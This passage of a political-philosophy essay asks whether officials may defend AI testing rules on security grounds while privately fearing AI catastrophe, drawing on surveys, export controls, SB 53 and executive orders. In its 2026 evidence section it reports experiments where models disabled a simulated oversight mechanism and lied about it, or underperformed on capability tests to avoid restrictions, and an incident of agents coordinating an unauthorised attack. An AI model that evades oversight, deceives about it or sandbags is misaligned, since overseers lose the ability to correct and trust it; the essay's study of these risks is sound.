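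The programme is also mostly about disease. Work on AI accounts for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A testing rule that cost companies $100 billion would have to lower it by about 1 in 6,500. So the argument supports cheap research much more easily than expensive restrictions, and it doesn't show that any particular rule is worth its cost.

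### What is left for future generations

A government that accepted the longtermist premise could go much further. Shulman and Thornley suggest it might build self-sustaining underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for these measures. They think most citizens would reject such a policy. They also think it would add little safety, because the most effective measures against extinction already pass the ordinary test.

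They also point out that each precaution makes the others less useful. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, which makes the total risk 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread and cut the total risk to 0.5 per cent. A warning system that halved the chance of a spreading disease destroying civilisation would then cut the total by only another 0.25 percentage points.

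Longtermism mainly adds a case for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild. These would save few people now alive. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for them, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them without endorsing the longtermist premise, just as it can protect a wilderness that most taxpayers will never visit without endorsing a philosophy of nature.

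Concern for future people can be a public reason. The public reasons that Rawls takes from the preamble to the Constitution include the blessings of liberty for "our posterity". But wanting our descendants to be free is different from thinking it would be a tragedy if there were none. Opinion on the second idea is unsettled. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

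The official puts the benefit of preventing catastrophe at 50. Suppose 15 of that comes from protecting people now alive and 35 from protecting the existence of future generations. Because 15 exceeds the rule's cost of 10, she can defend the rule by her own estimates without mentioning future generations. If only 6 came from protecting people now alive, the rule would depend on a premise that reasonable citizens may reject. She could state that premise honestly, but on the consensus view it would not justify the rule.

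Shulman and Thornley also consider whether longtermists should support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in public while privately lobbying governments to go beyond it. They reject this, partly out of respect for other citizens' preferences. They also warn that people who expect longtermists to misuse power will keep them away from it, which would be worse for present and future generations. They think longtermists should argue for their view openly and accept the political limits set by other people's willingness to pay.

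### How public reason treats disputed science

The claim about probability is the hardest to classify. Rawls says citizens may appeal to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". All estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are controversial, so a literal reader of Rawls would exclude them.

Badano and Bonotti argue in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that Rawls's test for conclusions is too strict. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but they disagree sharply about how fast the climate will change and what adaptation can achieve in each region. Legislators need answers to those questions. If they could use only undisputed conclusions, they would have very little science to work with.

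Badano and Bonotti therefore defend accessibility. On their account, a reason is accessible if the speaker makes no gross error, by shared standards, in holding it, even if other people think she is wrong. For science, they take the shared standards from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. Two scientists can weigh these qualities differently and reach opposite conclusions without either making a gross error, such as ignoring a known counterexample.

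Most citizens cannot check a climate model, but Badano and Bonotti think an argument based on one can still be accessible to them. The argument must be one that a person of normal abilities could have learned to follow if she had spent her time differently, and people must also agree that the standards used to judge it apply to its subject. A follower of Kant may accept conceptual analysis in mathematics but deny that it can prove anything about God, so arguments for God's existence that rely on it are inaccessible to him.

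Science can study AI systems and the people who build them. An official who says there is a serious chance of catastrophe gives a reason that a sceptic can examine and reject if she sets out her evidence, but not if she puts the chance at 23 per cent and can say only that the figure feels right.

Most convergence theorists prefer the standard of intelligibility, which her fear meets more easily because it need only follow from her own beliefs and standards. But everyone else must have sufficient reason for the rule too. Her fear gives no such reason to a software company owner who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and his doubt counts as an intelligible objection. The looser standard thus makes her fear easier to admit but a law based on it harder to justify. Tyndal's version of convergence, which requires shared standards of evidence, would at least test the owner's doubt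 as well as her fear.

### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from a principle close to public reason. They hold that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast, it must be able to explain the forecast to the companies and users who lose by the restriction. They consider three ways to do this:

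- **From past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. AI has never caused a human extinction, and the extinction of animal species says little about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- **From theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics, so they can estimate how often a huge one will occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
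- **From judgement.** A forecaster can offer an educated guess, but such guesses about AI differ enormously.

Their evidence on judgement comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among people with strong records in forecasting other events, the median was 0.38 per cent.

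Track records cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so greatly exaggerates rare dangers. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

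This is a strong argument against treating any single number as a measurement, but a weaker one against acting on the danger. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent, nobody can say that it is negligible. A reader who replied to the essay similarly argued that uncertainty undermines the claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. Liberals generally agree, but the burden should be heavier for a ban than for a test or a research grant.

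Their principle is also stricter than accessibility, since a reasonable person can reject an accessible reason. They call their objection to forecasts of AI extinction empirical and allow that better evidence could change the position, so the dispute is within shared standards. This differs from the Kantian's objection, which denies that conceptual analysis applies to God at all.

Even the lower forecasts could support some spending. A risk of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about 0.05 per cent a decade, if it stays constant. If $10 billion of research removed a tenth of one decade's risk, Shulman and Thornley's cautious method would value the benefit at about $32 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this calculation, because they think the lower forecasts may also be vast overestimates. They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.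 By the official's figures, the testing rule meets that condition in Cases 1 and 2, where its security benefit alone exceeds its cost, but not in Cases 3 and 4.

### Evidence and opinion in 2026

Since that essay appeared, researchers have learned more about some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine control, that tend to use that ability, and that people deploy where they can do harm, and researchers can investigate each of these conditions.

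Some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The situations were artificial, and the models often failed in basic ways or got caught.

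According to the same report, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of it. The report found too little evidence to determine whether their capabilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk. It also found that agents still failed reliably at longer tasks, but the length of task they could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would more than double again by the end of 2026, so such findings date quickly. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as being about particular component capabilities, not the ability of current systems to cause full loss of control. Despite this uncertainty, California's Senate Bill 53 already counts loss of control among the incidents that developers must report,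 as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes.

Surveys can show whether a belief is confined to one sect, but they cannot make a reason public, because a majority may share a prejudice. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those who answered that question said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the number of answers as 1,321. It also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers produced the 10 per cent in its title. Those answers are hardly independent evidence, since models are trained on what people have written.

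O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3 per cent named existential risk. The team counted alignment and control separately from existential risk, and 4 per cent named it. About 11 per cent named malicious use.

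These results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. Neither sample reliably represents the field, and only 7.6 per cent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited responded. AI researchers may also not be the best judges of extinction risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

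Specialists in AI risk are more alarmed. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Because a computer failure could meet this definition through financial losses alone, these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

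Many people accept that the danger deserves attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Someone could agree while thinking extinction very unlikely, and both polls are now old. Still, a belief that this many voters take seriously is hard to call the creed of a small group.

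### Security forecasts

The official's security reason is easier to test against evidence when it concerns familiar harms. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so investigators can count the attacks and see which defences work. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about disease. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Cutting the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and this calculation does not require forecasting anything unprecedented.

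Other security forecasts have no such record. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, and one estimate cited by Shulman and Thornley puts the annual chance of a crisis like the one over Cuba leading to an American–Russian war between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent, a 25-fold range. Scientists also disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world. Yet few people would object if a government cited the danger of nuclear war to defend an arms treaty. The Queensland study relied on expert judgement for cyberattacks and weapons development too. If disputed judgements disqualify the fear of losing control of AI as a public reason, they also disqualify the fear that AI will help someone build a new weapon.

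Secrecy is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed people about AI and American national security between April and July 2026, and 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. As is normal for a survey, the institute kept individual responses confidential and published totals and unattributed quotations. Readers can therefore learn how many respondents were worried but cannot examine each one's reasons.

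Classified intelligence is even harder to examine. Badano and Bonotti's standard covers arguments that are difficult to understand, because a citizen could have studied climate science instead of law. It does not obviously cover secret files, because a different education would not have given her access to them. Shulman and Thornley's evidence about nuclear accidents and false alarms includes accounts that governments once kept classified, so citizens at the time could not have weighed them. Legislators with security clearance can inspect a file on the public's behalf, but the public then has to trust those legislators.

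Suppose published experiments make the official fear a loss of control over AI, and an intelligence briefing makes her fear a rival state's military gain. A sceptical engineer can repeat the experiments and tell her what she has misread, but he cannot read the briefing. If her speech mentions only the rival state, she leaves out the reason he can check and gives him one he has to take on trust.

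## What the record shows about security reasons for AI rules

Officials can keep an intelligence briefing secret, but they usually have to publish a reason for a rule. Since 2022 the American and British governments have defended several AI measures on security grounds, and critics have accused some of the people behind such measures of hiding another purpose.

To show that an official gave a covert justification, an accuser needs evidence that she had existential concerns, that they were her main reason for the measure, and that she withheld them. Most accusers have less evidence than this. Published documents can show that an official didn't mention a fear, but she may not have had it. Grants and shared employers show an association, but an official with those ties could hold almost any belief.

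### Chips, China and the size of the lead

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau also cited an American intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Its statement of background does not mention losing control of AI.

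The bureau considered the matter urgent. The controls took effect between 7 and 21 October, while the public had until 12 December to comment, so critics could dispute the reasons only once the controls were in force.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had given a broader reason in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For the most important ones, such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". This goes beyond keeping chips out of weapons laboratories, because a general lead would also serve another of Sullivan's stated aims, helping American industry.

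In the speech and the rule, officials openly state one motive, strategic competition with China, and neither contains evidence of a hidden one. Someone worried about existential risk from AI could also welcome the controls, since fewer powerful chips would mean fewer places where anyone could build a dangerous system, but that does not show that the officials shared this worry.

### Loss of control as a security risk

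Biden came closer to stating the larger fear a year later. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a class of powerful models by their ability to do things that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

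Three days after Biden signed the order, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published notes that treated all three as potential national security risks (CNAS 2023). On that reading, an official who fears losing control of AI can truthfully call her fear a security reason. The official with the testing rule could therefore mention loss of control and still use the language of security.

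The order's wording still falls well short of expressing concern about existential risk. A model could evade control by deceiving its developer without endangering anyone's life, and the phrase about evasion of control may also cover a criminal who uses a model to hide from the authorities. Biden's statement of purpose mentions fraud, bias, lost jobs and national security, but not extinction. When he told the Energy Department to build tools for testing models, his minimum list covered nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats but left out evasion of control. The order is good evidence that the White House considered loss of control a risk, but it doesn't establish how much that risk influenced the policy. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

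California's legislators used plainer words in their findings for SB 53, included in AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They cited concern about catastrophic risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks "and loss of control". Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, which covers disasters far smaller than the end of humanity. Qualifying incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

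Supporters of an earlier bill, SB 1047, had gone further. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called it a strong framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and the findings in SB 53 do not mention extinction. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, still gave loss of control as a reason for SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. His office was quoting the expert group that Newsom set up when he vetoed SB 1047. This counts against reading the change as a retreat into safer language. Anyone could also find the omission by comparing two public documents.

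SB 53 also imposes something like a duty of sincerity on companies, though not on legislators. A developer of the most powerful models must not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks those models pose, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it requires some candour as well as sincerity. A developer that removes material from a published safety document to protect secrets must also describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as secrecy allows.

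### New names for the safety institutes

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* justifies the change by citing the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

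Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. He promised to place the letter in the libraries of both Houses, where members of parliament could read it. The press release had mentioned criminals and weapons but not this other danger. The letter is evidence that Kyle believed the danger was possible, or was at least willing to say so, and it suggests that the omission was a choice of emphasis. It does not show how much this possibility influenced the renaming.

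In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

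The word "demonstrable" makes it unlikely that Lutnick was concealing a concern about human extinction. An official who wanted the centre to study extinction under the heading of security would hardly limit it to risks that someone can already demonstrate. Lutnick more likely left extinction out because he did not fear it or did not think it was the centre's business.

### A classified threshold

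On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*. He told security agencies to create a classified process for assessing how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and to decide when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer such models for government inspection for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

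The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump's stated aims were to defend computer systems, protect American technology from theft, and develop the country's AI capabilities, and he did not mention loss of control.

Officials can give a sincere reason for a rule while keeping its threshold secret, but the secrecy makes the reason harder to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal to change the order. It points out that the public has no definition of a covered frontier model, and that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, independent research centres would assess the models, and the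 government would publish its criteria for trusted partners.

Tests of hacking ability could also serve someone who mainly fears a model acting on its own. The federation describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through message boards that nobody had authorised. The incident was both a cyberattack and a failure of human control. Someone worried about existential risk therefore has a reason to favour the order, but this overlap is not evidence that the people who wrote it shared that worry.

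### Politicians who state the larger fear

Other politicians have been more direct. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as "We need to draw a line in the sand". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement.

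In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. The sponsors made their worry about superintelligence explicit in the bill's title rather than hiding it behind security arguments.

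These examples weaken the excuse that an official cannot mention such a fear in public. They are weaker evidence of how openness affects a proposal's chances. Congress has not passed the ban, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. SB 53 passed with loss of control among its findings, but it mainly requires companies to publish plans and report dangers, a much lighter burden than a ban. That lighter burden may explain better than the difference in candour why SB 53 passed and the ban has not.

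### Accusations of a hidden reason

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that when Lutnick renamed the American institute, he also complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was alleging a pretext, but he gave no evidence of motive and did not mention existential concern. He also named no official or rule, so nobody in particular could answer the accusation.

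Politico reported in December 2023 that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped draft Biden's order, including its reporting requirements for AI companies. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A RAND spokesman confirmed that its staff had taken part and said that RAND existed to share research with policymakers.

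The report gives evidence of an association and of influence on the text, but it does not show that Biden or his officials shared the funder's fears, or that those fears explain why they adopted the requirements. The order itself also weakens the accusation of concealment, because it lists evasion of human control among the dangers, and someone trying to hide that worry would have deleted the line.

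In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI, alleged a different motive. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would help it against competitors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spares smaller companies. The law does reserve its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That weakens the charge but does not disprove it, because a large company can have commercial reasons for supporting a rule as well as honest fears. In any case, Sacks alleged that Anthropic was using fear to hide a profit motive, which is the reverse of hiding fear behind security reasons.

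Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also treat existential risk as the pretext. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations invoke it, along with a supposed arms race against China, to speed up military use of AI that would fail established safety standards. Much of their case concerns how these groups have changed the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case". Such changes can show that standards are slipping, but not what anyone privately believes, and Khlaaf and Myers West allow that some of the weakening may be inadvertent.

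In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht explains why people might substitute one reason for another. He thinks Republicans have little appetite for regulating a commercial technology but might accept rules to make a strategic one safer, so safety advocates may find it useful to talk about national security. He adds that leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and that defence firms could win contracts. These incentives are a reason to look for covert justifications, but Leicht does not identify an official who has offered one.

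American courts have considered another alleged motive for a security decision. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ("Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026).

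The California court made a finding about motive, and no such finding supports any of the accusations about hidden existential concern. But the courts reached opposite results on closely related decisions, partly because they applied different laws. Even when judges have heard from both sides, a security reason can be hard to separate from a suspected motive.

### The incentive to choose another reason

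Officials may expect an open appeal to existential risk to persuade fewer people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States through online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, which prevented people from rating everything highly. The team weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

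Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons had modest success and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last with most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This gives the AI official some incentive to talk about weapons instead of extinction. But if she cared only about persuading people, she would talk about jobs. The test covered only one of her three security arguments, leaving out cyberattacks and a rival state's military gain.

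The scores are also relative, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, but did not check whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a representative. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a danger, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health.

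The team members hold existential concerns themselves, and say in a footnote that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act. They nevertheless advise campaigners to begin with harms such as job losses, because the resulting rules, including safety tests before release and independent audits, could also reduce catastrophic risks. But they published this advice openly, and a campaigner who followed it might sincerely believe that the nearer harms justify the rules. They were also advising campaigners and policymakers, not explaining a rule that they had made themselves. They admit that the plan could stall at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

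In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied the language of 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each label appeared and which ones appeared together. This let them distinguish language about threats, which identifies an enemy and supports exceptional measures, from language about risks, which supports precautions and ongoing management.

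Biden's order mostly used the language of risk. "Regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of its labels and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent. Most of the technical and scientific texts presented AI as a danger to humanity, whereas government texts more often referred to the nation.

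That contrast fits the suspicion that officials who fear for humanity present their fear as a concern about national security. It also fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's explanation that government institutions write differently because their mandates and politics differ. A national security commission will discuss adversaries whatever its members privately fear. The sample is small, the researchers chose it themselves, and their funder and employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, has an interest in the subject.

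Neither study measures officials' sincerity. Trippenbach and colleagues asked members of the public which messages they found compelling, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed documents that would read the same whether or not their writers believed them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an American rule requiring AI companies to guard their most advanced models so that China cannot copy them. The rule would also help keep those models from terrorists and might reduce the chance of AI progress speeding up out of control. Officials worried about either China or extinction could therefore draft the same rule and publish the same explanation for it.

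## How each view judges the four cases

In all four cases, the hypothetical official's testing rule costs 10, she estimates its benefit in guarding against catastrophe at 50, and she publicly defends it on security grounds alone. She estimates the security benefit at 14 in Cases 1 and 2, but it motivates her only in Case 1. She estimates it at 6 in Case 3 and at 0 in Case 4, where her audience believes it is 14.

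The table assumes she says, "The tests are worth their cost because they will protect us from attack," without mentioning catastrophe. None of the writers discusses her. Verdicts with an asterisk are inferred from the wording of a principle, and the others follow something the writer says about a similar case.

| View | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quong's principle | Passes* | Passes* | Fails* | Fails |
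| Schwartzman's amended principle | Passes | Passes* | Fails | Fails |
| Audi's motive requirement, applied to the reason she states | Passes if security alone would move her* | Fails* | Fails* | Fails |
| Carey's honesty principle | Passes* | Passes* | Fails unless she adds that security is not enough* | Fails unless she adds that she disbelieves the reason |
| Billingham's convergence condition | Probably passes* | Probably passes* | Probably fails* | Fails if a false belief is her audience's only reason |
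| Wong's trustee argument | Passes* | Passes if people can assess her fear by shared standards* | Probably fails* | Fails |
| Consequentialist defence of secrecy | Depends on results* | Depends on results* | Depends on results* | Depends on results* |

The row for Audi uses an extended version of his requirement. Her fear of catastrophe would meet the requirement as he worded it. A consequentialist must estimate how much her silence helps the rule and how much harm exposure would do before filling in the last row. Exposure would probably do less harm in Cases 1 and 2, where she could still defend the reason she gave.

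### A sufficient reason that is not the main one

Quong, Schwartzman and Carey all judge the official by what she believes, so she passes under their principles in both Case 1 and Case 2. She fails in Case 2 under the extended version of Audi's requirement.

However, her motive has not distorted her judgement about security. If she set her fear aside, she would still think the rule worth having, by 14 to 10. She therefore meets the strong sincerity constraint in *Motive Matters*, which depends on what a person would conclude without her private convictions. She has given the people bound by the rule a reason that she believes and that they can examine. They would seem to gain nothing more if that reason also motivated her.

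They may still have a complaint if she has given them a false impression of why the rule exists. In *Political deception*, Newey gives the example of Brendan, who stays all night at Brenda's but tells his traditionalist mother that he stayed until nine in the evening. This is true, since he was there at nine, but he wants her to infer that he then left. Newey sees no significant moral difference between this and telling her outright that he left at nine. He also considers the excuse that listeners like the mother help to deceive themselves by inferring more than the speaker said, and answers that a victim's part in her own deception does not obviously make it less wrong.

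In Case 2 the official is in Brendan's position if she expects people to conclude that hackers prompted the rule. In Case 1 that conclusion would be partly true, though people might still overestimate how much hackers mattered to her. She could avoid most of the problem by adding, "This is not my only reason for wanting the tests." Her listeners would then know there was more to ask about.

Wong's verdict on Case 2 depends on whether people can assess her fear by shared standards, because he thinks officials must base their decisions on accessible grounds as well as offer them.

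### A reason that is real but too weak

In Case 3 the official says the tests are worth their cost, which is false by her own estimates. Quong, Schwartzman and Carey would all object to this claim, but they would ask her to correct it in different ways.

Under Carey's principle, she only has to add that security alone would not justify the rule. Schwartzman would also require her to publish a reason she thinks sufficient, which means disclosing her fear. For Quong, the remedy depends on whether the fear of catastrophe is a reason citizens can share. If it is, the rule may be justified to them and she has only given the wrong argument for it. Otherwise she has to give up the rule as well as the argument.

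Wong would probably object too, since he expects officials to believe the reasons they offer, although his definition of accessibility does not require it.

Under Billingham's condition, her own estimate of 6 doesn't settle which laws she may support. Suppose she and a hospital manager agree that the tests would prevent three attacks on hospitals a year. She values this at 6 and the manager values it at 12, so the manager has sufficient reason for the rule and she can sincerely say so. The owner of a small software company also values it at 6, and he thinks the fear of catastrophe is foolish. If modestly correcting his beliefs would not change his mind, she has to conclude that the rule cannot be justified to him, and she may not support it, however many hospital managers agree with her.

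Billingham defends this strictness with an example in which Charlotte coercively interferes with Donald. To justify herself, she appeals to a value that Donald accepts, but his other values completely outweigh it here. Billingham thinks Charlotte engages with Donald's point of view to some degree, but picks out the reasons that favour her and ignores his conclusive reasons against the interference. An official who tells the software company only that security matters does much the same.

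The verdicts in Cases 1 and 2 are only probable because the company's owner could also block the rule in those cases if he put its total benefit below 10.

### A threat the official thinks unreal

Convergence theorists let people rely on reasons they themselves reject, but whether this allows the speech in Case 4 depends on what the official and her audience disagree about. As the case stands, they disagree about a fact, because she thinks the tests would stop no attacks. Billingham says it is insincere to treat a law as justified to someone by information one knows to be false.

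A disagreement about values would be different. Suppose everyone agrees that the tests would keep powerful models from a rival state for an extra six months. Her listeners value this military advantage at 14, but she values it at 0 because she does not care which country is ahead. Her listeners have made no mistake that evidence could correct, so by Billingham's reasoning she may count their patriotism as a reason they have for the rule, as long as she doesn't pretend to share it. Quong would allow her to offer the argument only if she thought they were justified in valuing the advantage.

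The distinction is harder to apply when the ministry holds the evidence. Billingham corrects people's beliefs only with information they could easily obtain, and outsiders cannot easily obtain secret test results. Read literally, this would let the official rely on the public's false belief by keeping secret the results that disprove it. It is more sensible to also correct people's beliefs with any information she could easily give them.

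If the evidence is public but experts dispute it, her listeners may reasonably believe that the tests work even though she doesn't. She can then believe that the rule is justified to them, as long as she doesn't present the experts' forecast as her own.

Carey's principle would allow an even odder speech, in which the official could say, "I think these tests would stop no attacks, but you think they would, so you should support them." Her listeners would ask why she wanted the rule, and she would have to disclose her fear or refuse to answer. Wong would call the speech manipulation even though the official was open about her disbelief.

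### When the evidence changes

Suppose the official starts in Case 1, and then a new study shows that criminals can get round many of the tests. Her estimate of the security benefit falls from 14 to 8, below the cost of 10. Her estimate of the benefit against catastrophe remains 50, so she still wants the rule. Her old speech is still on the ministry's website.

She was sincere when she gave the speech, but what Chrisman calls discursive integrity now requires her to correct it.

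None of the writers on sincerity discusses this situation, so these are inferences about what each would require. Schwartzman's principle requires her to publish a reason she believes is sufficient, and that reason is now her fear of catastrophe. The judges he writes about decide a case once, but a ministry enforces a rule every day, so it makes sense to apply the duty for as long as she defends the rule. Audi would let her keep the rule on the same terms, because her fear is secular and motivates her.

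Quong would let the official defend the rule by citing her fear only if citizens could share that reason. Wong would allow it only if they could assess the reason. Otherwise she would have to withdraw the rule or narrow it to what security justifies. For example, she could test only for hacking skills, if that cost 5 and kept 7 of the 8 in benefits.

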